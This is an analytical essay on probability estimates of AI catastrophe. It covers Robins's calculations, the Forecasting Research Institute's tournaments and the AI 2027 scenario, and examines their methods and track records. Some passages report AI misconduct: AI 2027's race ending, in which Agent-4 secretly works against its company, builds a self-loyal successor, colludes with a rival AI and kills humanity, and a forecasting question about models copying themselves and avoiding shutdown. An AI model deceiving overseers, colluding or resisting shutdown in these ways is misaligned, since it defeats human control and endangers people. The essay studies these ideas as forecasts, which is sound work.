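Even so, Cappelen and colleagues think the chance of doom is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, there is at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. Alignment and oversight would then need to succeed more than 75% of the time to keep the chance of doom below 5%. They consider that too optimistic. They doubt oversight because it must work almost perfectly for a very long time, yet relies on fallible people and switches. At a risk of one in a thousand a year, for example, humanity would have about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years.

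The argument therefore depends heavily on its time frame of a few thousand years. Its definition of "doom" also includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of human autonomy. Five percent spread evenly over 3,000 years is less than 0.002% a year, so a reader can accept the paper's conclusion and still think Hubinger's estimate for the next decade is hundreds of times too high. The total also depends on the list of safeguards. If the moderate optimist added a fifth safeguard with an even chance of working, the total would fall from 6.25% to about 3%. The paper acknowledges that there may be other safeguards but treats them as unlikely to rescue the strong optimist.

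Dividing the estimate into steps does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since someone must still guess the probability of each step. But some steps may be easier to check than the total. Another five years of AI progress would be evidence about a technical plateau, and an international treaty would be evidence about a cultural plateau, whether or not a catastrophe had occurred.

Breaking an estimate into steps also shows whether it includes efforts to prevent the disaster, which is unclear from a single figure. Another reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that an asteroid estimate can give the risk if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because the companies that make AI more powerful also work on controlling it as part of making a useful product. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a note that the chance of doom given a particular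 safety strategy would be more useful for decisions. Hubinger states no condition for his 10%, so readers can't tell whether it already allows for governments responding to warnings like his.

### From 3% to 17% in a year

Robins has published his whole calculation twice, so readers can see why his estimate changed. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), he worked through eleven claims that the podcaster Liron Shapira had listed as reasons to reject AI doom. For instance, he gave a 15% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by 2040. Multiplying his answers gave an "inside view", the result of the argument alone, of about 31%. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because past doom prophecies had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI companies and governments also seemed unworried. The result was a 2.76% chance of doom by 2040. He later put the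 inside view at 37.5%, which raised the result to 3.38%.

In August 2026 Robins's figure was 17.42%, five times his earlier one. His inside view had risen only to 42.2%. He had become more confident about AI progress and less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness, but more hopeful about catching a dangerous AI in time, because recent incidents had attracted attention. He had also replaced the three multipliers with a weighted average that gave 60% weight to the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% to his inside view.

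| Method | Inside view of 37.5% | Inside view of 42.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: multiply by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 2026: 60% weight on superforecasters | 15.5% | 17.4% |

Changing the inside view alone would have raised Robins's estimate by about 0.4 percentage points, and changing the method alone would have raised it by about 12. Robins says the method accounts for most of the rise. He had called his multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds of a claim, not its probability. The same three factors would have given about 5% if he had applied them correctly to odds of 37.5 to 62.5. Under the old method, no argument about AI could have raised his estimate above 9%.

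He admits that the new method is also partly arbitrary. If he had given the superforecasters a weight of 80%, his estimate would have been about 9%. He also averaged his first estimate, which was for 2040, with a superforecasters' figure for 2050 and for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. The fivefold rise in his headline number over fourteen months therefore doesn't show that AI became five times as dangerous.

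Part of the change comes from Robins dropping the multiplier for failed past warnings. He argues that most prophets of doom were cranks or zealots, whereas leading experts have warned only twice, over nuclear weapons and AI, that their own field's innovations might cause extinction. He adds that the absence of a past extinction proves little, because no one would have survived to record it.

His definition of the relevant warnings leaves out Ehrlich and the MIT study *The Limits to Growth*. Both show that capable academics can be very confident about a catastrophe and wrong about its date or cause. The argument that nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction does not apply to them either, since the famines Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of people alive.

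## A forecasting tournament that tied long-range risk to near-term questions

Robins's revised estimate gives more weight to the superforecasters than to his own argument, although their record comes from questions that resolve within a year or two, such as who will win a foreign election or what gold will cost. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to try to connect such questions with long-range risks. Participants estimated the chances of global disasters by 2100 and answered questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, so the organisers could later check whether the accurate short-range forecasters were more or less worried than the rest.

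### Participants, stages and payments

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or climate. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, called the experts "in many ways a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so a random sample of specialists might have been less worried.

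In the first stage, participants worked alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, mostly in written comments. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

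For the short-range questions, the institute set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, a category that includes the Brier score. It could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters, so it rewarded long-range forecasts through reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates without payment, then predicted the superforecasters' and experts' estimates and earned more for closer predictions. The institute also offered bonuses to people who predicted others well and wrote persuasive explanations.

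Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what a careful group will conclude, on the theory that they must weigh the evidence carefully to do so. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested it on questions with known answers. As Karger describes the experiment, 500 members of the public simply gave their forecasts, 500 earned money for accuracy, and 500 earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one. But those questions resolved soon, and superforecasters are known to be good at such questions, so the experiment cannot show that their opinion about 2100 is an equally good substitute for the truth.

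The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that participants who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of every risk. However, superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. Both groups predicted the experts' forecasts equally well. This weakens the result as evidence for the low estimates.

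### The estimates for 2100

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. The table gives the median estimates. The AI figures in the last column come from the AI experts and the nuclear figure from the nuclear experts.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
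| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | About 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts put the chance of human extinction from AI about eight times higher than the superforecasters did. The two groups agreed about natural causes, which is one of Karger's favourite results because it shows that the experts did not inflate every small risk. Both groups could start from geologists' and astronomers' long records of asteroid impacts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) notes a similar pattern in other questions, where the groups gave close answers on climate warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, but disagreed about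 events that had never happened.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. An institute employee thought the format would have affected the tournament's participants less, because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute had not tested the effect on them, and even a much smaller effect could account for an eightfold difference between two groups.

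### Four months without agreement

Discussion barely narrowed the gap between the groups, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Some of the reasons were practical. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, says he noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with. He also complains that the organisers spread the debate over 59 questions when a few central ones needed most of the time. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

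Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. If participants had been methodically weighing uncertain evidence, four months of argument should have brought their views closer together. In support, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

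The overestimate suggests a bias, but the difference between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence of one, because someone can believe without contradiction that AI will look much the same to everyone for a few years and become dangerous afterwards. Hubinger, for example, thinks present models are fairly safe and future ones may kill everyone.

Participants who thought the risk from AI was high also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Karger suspects that people hold a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. If so, an argument about AI would not change an estimate that rests mostly on that belief.

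### Why near-term questions might help

Waiting until 2100 would not settle the dispute. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving, and the AI experts gave it 97%. If humanity survives, someone who trusted the two groups equally beforehand should raise their confidence in the superforecasters only from 50% to 50.7%.

The tournament's near-term questions offer a way around this if people who disagree about 2100 also disagree about something sooner. Suppose one engineer expects a dam to burst within fifty years and another does not. If only the first expects next spring's inspection to find cracks, the result will help the town council decide whom to believe. If both expect the same cracks, the inspection won't help the council choose between them.

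The tournament participants most and least worried about AI had opposite views of 2100 but gave similar answers to 45 shorter-range questions, including three about scores on AI tests in 2030. Avital Morris, writing with the institute's staff about future plans, concedes that when both sides expect the same results in 2030, those results will not show who is right about 2100.

Superforecasters and experts gave different answers to several AI questions due by 2025, which made the first scoring more informative than it might have been. However, the split between these groups did not quite match the split between people who were less worried about long-range risk and those who were more worried.

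### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports how much probability each group had given to what happened. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. MATH consists of mathematics competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Another question was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

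| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level Olympiad result | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes had been independent, they would have favoured the experts by about 65 to one, the product of the first four ratios. But they were far from independent, because better language models contributed to all four, so the evidence may be worth little more than a single ratio of about three to one. That is still stronger evidence than survival to 2100 could provide, and it took three years to obtain.

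Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. The experts were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. Specialists in both AI and climate expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the AI specialists more accurate and the climate specialists less accurate.

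Individual participants of either kind did not beat the simple rules of assuming nothing will change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Skilled forecasters have little opportunity to stand out on a set of questions where "no change" scores so well.

The institute then checked whether more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so these data do not show that the best forecasters are either more or less worried than the others. A stricter test would use only the AI questions, since skill at predicting hydrogen prices may have little to do with skill at predicting AI. But that measure would be very noisy, because it would rest on a handful of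 questions that all depend on the same technology.

Early scoring also disadvantages anyone who expects slow progress. A forecaster who says an AI milestone will probably come after 2040 is shown to be mistaken as soon as it comes in 2025, but one who wrongly expects it by 2030 can't be shown to be mistaken until then. The experts had better results on AI in 2025, but the deadlines for their boldest forecasts have not yet passed. One of the next questions to resolve is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

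### What would change people's minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, to find better near-term questions. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worriers were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks both groups read, argued in writing and on video calls, and looked for what the organisers called cruxes. These were questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That term meant human extinction or a collapse of population or the economy lasting at least a million years. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

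| Median answer | Sceptics | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
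| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they continued to disagree. Three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention AI had begun to receive from politicians and the public after GPT-4's release, not to anything the sceptics had said.

Nearly all participants expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon, including whether AI systems would commonly develop dangerous goals, whether killing every human would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worriers pointed to the many large animal species that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics were also less impressed by theoretical arguments with several steps, such as the one in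 which Cappelen and colleagues multiply the probabilities of four failures.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The worriers said they would worry less if nobody had found such abilities by then. Yet the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

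The reduction is so small partly because the calculation weights each answer by its probability. A finding that would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten has little effect on the result when they consider it so unlikely. If the finding never comes, they need to lower their estimate only from 0.1% to about 0.09% to be consistent, since the probability-weighted average of their possible later estimates has to equal the present one.

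The two sides also wanted different evidence. The questions that mattered most to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully, while those that mattered most to the worriers were mostly about progress in aligning AI. Many advances in AI capability, and AI's near-term effects on the economy, would have done little to change either side's view of the risk. The superforecasters' most conspicuous mistakes in 2022 were about benchmark scores, which measure AI capability, a subject on which the two sides had largely stopped disagreeing.

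In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024), experts built diagrams that link extinction by 2100 to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. Eight forecasters, most of them superforecasters, then said how much each event would change their estimate. The questions from the diagrams that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. This result is preliminary because there were only eight forecasters, and since the popular questions were almost uninformative, the better ones may still not be very informative.

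### The panel of 2026

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy for forecasts roughly once a month. Repeated questions have an advantage over a single tournament because they show when opinions change and by how much.

In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, AI had to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives by 2100, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Progress again outpaced their forecasts of nearer events. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*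 (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The superforecasters no longer expected general AI later than the experts did, yet their estimate of the danger had hardly moved. In the 2022 tournament, their median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2.13%. In May and June 2026 it was 2.4%, according to figures Robins reports. The comparison is rough because the group's membership and the exact wording of the question may differ. AI repeatedly exceeded their forecasts during those four years, but this seems to have changed their expectations of the technology far more than their estimate of its risk.

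Someone who thinks fast progress is itself dangerous will say the forecasters failed to learn from their mistakes. The forecasters could answer that they had always expected powerful AI this century, and that its early arrival does not show that it will kill anyone. The scored questions cannot settle this disagreement, because they were about when AI would reach certain abilities, not whether people would lose control of it.

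### Agreeing in advance

Morris and the institute proposed that in future projects each side should agree beforehand which near-term results would change its estimate of the long-range risk. The 2024 report gives an example. A worrier starts with a risk estimate of 25% and gives a reassuring event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, equals the starting 25%, as consistency requires.

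A commitment like this gives an answer to Stewart Brand's question about how long a believer should wait before admitting an error. A worrier who gives only the 25% can explain away whatever happens, but one who had published all these figures would break an explicit promise by still saying 25% after the reassuring event.

The commitment is not evidence for the numbers in it. By Bayes' rule, the worrier's figures imply that the reassuring event has about a 25% chance of happening if humanity is going to survive the century and about a 5% chance if it is not. Nobody has seen a world in which humanity does not survive, so the fivefold difference is a judgement, much like the original 25%. Another person could accept the same event, date and resolution rule and reasonably give the result no weight.

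In 2023, some participants said in advance what evidence would change their estimates, and the questions about METR's findings will resolve in 2030. The sceptics said they would raise their risk estimate to 1% if METR or a similar body reported that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The worriers' estimate, at 20%, would still be twenty times as high. In eight weeks of searching, neither side found a question for 2030 that could be expected to bring the two estimates much closer.

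## AI 2027, a scenario with dates

The tournament's organisers scored forecasters on separate questions. A forecaster can also write a dated account of everything he expects to happen, which readers can compare with the news. Daniel Kokotajlo did this in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he had left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly. His co-authors were Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI safety, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student.

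### A story that runs to 2030

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. The story advances a few months at a time through 2025 and 2026, then month by month through 2027. The authors started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and rewrote the whole story several times. According to the AI Futures Project's online version, they also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than 100 people.

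In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI makes the company's research on algorithms 50% faster by early 2026. China steals a later model in February 2027. AI systems then pass four milestones in the nine months from March.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human AI engineers, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the mental work of the best human AI researchers | August 2027 |
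| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. The evidence is inconclusive, and the Chinese rival is two months behind. In October, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the model. The story splits into two endings at this point.

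In the AI Futures Project's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and officials come to trust the successor because it is very useful to them. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace and merge into one system. In mid-2030 that system releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. In the "slowdown" ending, which branches off at the same vote, humans remain in control.

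AI 2027 places human extinction in mid-2030. Of the four parts of a warning, it gives an event, a date and a condition (that the company continues with Agent-4), but no probability.

### What the authors said about its status

Kokotajlo's team called their scenario a best guess and wrote "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They wanted to make claims that could turn out to be wrong, so that people could judge years later who had been right. Ehrlich, by contrast, had called his scenarios possibilities and denied that they were predictions.

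The authors also admitted in the print edition that "much of this is guesswork", and online they compared their task to predicting the course of a third world war in 2027. In a box warning of growing uncertainty, they called the forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because up to then they had mostly extended existing trends. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, the nine months between the first milestone and the last would become 45, and superintelligence would arrive in December 2030, after the story's date for extinction.

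The detail also makes the story as a whole unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is valuable to work through specific hypotheses even when a particular one is improbable.

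The extinction ending is more than just one of two illustrations, however. The authors wrote it first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step, and then looked for the most likely route to a better outcome from the same starting point. They also stressed that they were not recommending the slowdown ending as a plan.

### The year in the title

When the team began drafting in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists both men's forecasts since 2018. In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, and Lifland's was then 2031. The year in the title was therefore earlier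 than either man's median when the scenario appeared. Alexander acknowledged the gap in the subtitle of his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The authors explain that 2027 was their mode, the most likely year. A mode often comes earlier than a median when a forecaster thinks something may happen soon but could also take decades. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total chance first passes 50%. This forecaster also gives an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

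The note about the mode appeared on the scenario's opening page on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Before that, readers had to open the supporting documents or explanatory boxes to learn how far the authors' medians were from the year in the title.

### The model and its critics

AI 2027 based its forecast of a superhuman coder on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of coding task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the data AI 2027 used, time horizons had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. According to AI 2027, if the trend continued to speed up, AIs could by March 2027 complete with 80% reliability tasks that take a skilled human years.

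The scenario depends almost entirely on AI progress speeding up. METR estimated that the best model of early 2025 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour. The table shows how long those tasks would be two years later if the first doubling in length takes four months and each later doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. It is an illustration, much simpler than the model behind AI 2027.

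| Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Doublings in 24 months | Time horizon after 24 months | Time horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 64 hours (8 working days) | Never |
| 10% | 8.7 | About 10 working weeks | After 40 months |
| 15% | 14.2 | About 9 working years | After 27 months |

Such a curve is also insensitive to its starting point. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, a model that started at one minute instead of one hour would reach the nine-year level less than two months later. A physicist who blogs as titotal raised this objection in June 2025 and complained that nobody had a good empirical or theoretical reason for choosing this kind of curve. He also pointed out that the graph most people had seen did not come from the authors' model.

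The authors accepted part of the criticism. In July 2025 they revised the model, which made its median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, although they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December they replaced the graph, saying they had made a mistake in generating the original curve, and at the end of that month they published a new model. Lifland had never fully relied on the old model. Its two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own was 2030 because he thought the model might be flawed.

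### Medians that moved both ways

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland attributed his July 2025 change to the corrected model and to a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. Early results from the new model led to his next change. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

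Both men then reversed direction and brought their forecasts forward. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI, shown in the last row of the table, also moved about a year and a half earlier. METR had improved its set of test tasks, and the newest models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5; both had previously assumed 5.5. The update also cited the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had passed $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

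Part of the change came from Kokotajlo cutting the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each accounts for roughly six months of the shift. Outsiders may disagree about when the automated coder milestone has been reached. The authors define it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, and no company has to make that choice.

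In August the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the forecasts had become slightly earlier again and that better evidence and a better model had made the team somewhat more confident in them.

Critics of doom warnings expect the predicted date to move later as it approaches. Whether Kokotajlo's has done so depends on the starting point. His median was 2029 in August 2021, 2027 in December 2022, and about 2029 again in April 2026. It therefore moved about two years later in the little over three years after December 2022, but barely changed from August 2021. Ehrlich postponed his main deadline by ten years after only three, and nothing in his text drew attention to the change.

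A published median still commits its author to little in any single case, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the event happens. Readers can compare a forecaster's successive medians to check whether new evidence changes the forecaster's mind, and in which direction.

### How the authors graded 2025

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened, and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For each of 15 numerical predictions, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates the speed of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 0.5 means half as fast.

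| Subject | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how one combines the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so an average over all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors averaged by category instead, which gave a lower figure, between 58% and 66%, because they thought computing power was a weaker sign of how capable AI was becoming. They published the results of both methods.

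Their score for time horizons depends on which curve is used for comparison. METR's measurements had risen at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve that readers saw in April 2025. A sceptic could reasonably hold them to the graph they published. The coding benchmark was also imperfect. An OpenAI audit published in February 2026 found faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems it examined, so some correct solutions had counted as failures.

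The lowest score, 17%, was for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. In a reply to an outside critic on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score mostly reflected a revised estimate of the level of uplift, and much less a revised estimate of its growth rate. The team had published the scenario before METR's experiment with programmers came out, and had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

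The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule. AI agents appeared in mid-2025 and ordinary users did not take to them, while coding agents spread quickly. Some of the predictions were easy, and the authors conceded that the passage about training models to follow written rules was already true when they wrote it. One reader gave the claim that companies "frequently" update their models a B or B-minus because nobody had defined "frequently".

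At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they estimated that the transition would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### Checks due in 2026, and the ending that nobody can grade

In AI 2027, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which is above the scenario's figure. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, well short of the scenario's figure with three months left in the year.

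Another prediction for 2026 may never be resolved, even though it specifies an event, a deadline and a number. In a typical model run on the scenario's schedule, AIs complete coding tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with 80% reliability by the end of the year. But in May METR reported that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

All these grades concern AI capabilities, company finances and other events before the extinction ending, not the ending itself. If the whole scenario ran at 65% of its pace, extinction would move from mid-2030 to early 2033, but that calculation assumes extinction happens and is no evidence that it will. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made a similar point about alignment, writing that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

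Kokotajlo and his co-authors have also published far less about the ending than about the dates. When a reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) asked how Kokotajlo's p(doom) had changed, he answered that he did not track it as closely as timelines. He thought bad news about governance and good news about technical work had roughly cancelled out.

A lack of disasters would not at first refute the race ending of "AI 2027", because the story itself includes a quiet period. In its 2028, safety advocates are ridiculed because the disasters they predicted have not occurred, and in 2029 trust in AI grows with every quiet week. But "AI 2027" also includes changes that nobody could miss. Factories produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, and economic growth is "stratospheric". An ordinary economy in 2029 would show that the story was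 wrong, or at least badly behind schedule, a year or more before its date for extinction.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also criticized the logic of the ending, and wanted individuals to have AI on their own machines that was explicitly loyal to them. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending, humanity never learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. The main question about the danger is whether people will learn this in time, and a benchmark score from 2025 is hardly evidence either way.

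*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds a similar gap even in forecasts of capabilities. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree by decades about when AI will match humans, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards that point. Accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle that dispute. Epoch gives this disagreement about benchmarks as a crucial difference between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

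### Recht's charge that these are design documents

In November 2026 Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, wrote that stories like *AI 2027* draw on conversations with engineers and on speeches by executives and investors. "They are design documents, not forecasts." He argues that people admire how many of the predictions were right but overlook that they restate targets companies are spending trillions of dollars to meet. Because he thinks engineers with enough money can make the world look the way they planned, the desires behind the forecasts trouble him more than the forecasts themselves.

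The authors' statements support part of this. AI 2027 lists Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI among its sources and opens with the chief executives' predictions of AGI within five years. In April 2026 the authors said that company researchers they respected still expected automation soon. They counted this as some evidence for early automation, although they gave such claims little weight. OpenAI's public target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, close to several of the dates in this section.

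But a forecast that rests on a plan is still a forecast and can be checked, just as passengers can record how often trains run later than the timetable. Progress on the coding benchmark and on uplift was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, although the companies were trying hard to raise both. No company plans to kill everyone in 2030, so that part of the scenario doesn't rest on a company's plan. If Recht is right, the grades for revenue and computing power are evidence that the authors understood the companies' plans, which is useful for predicting the next few years but much less useful for judging what a superintelligent AI would do.

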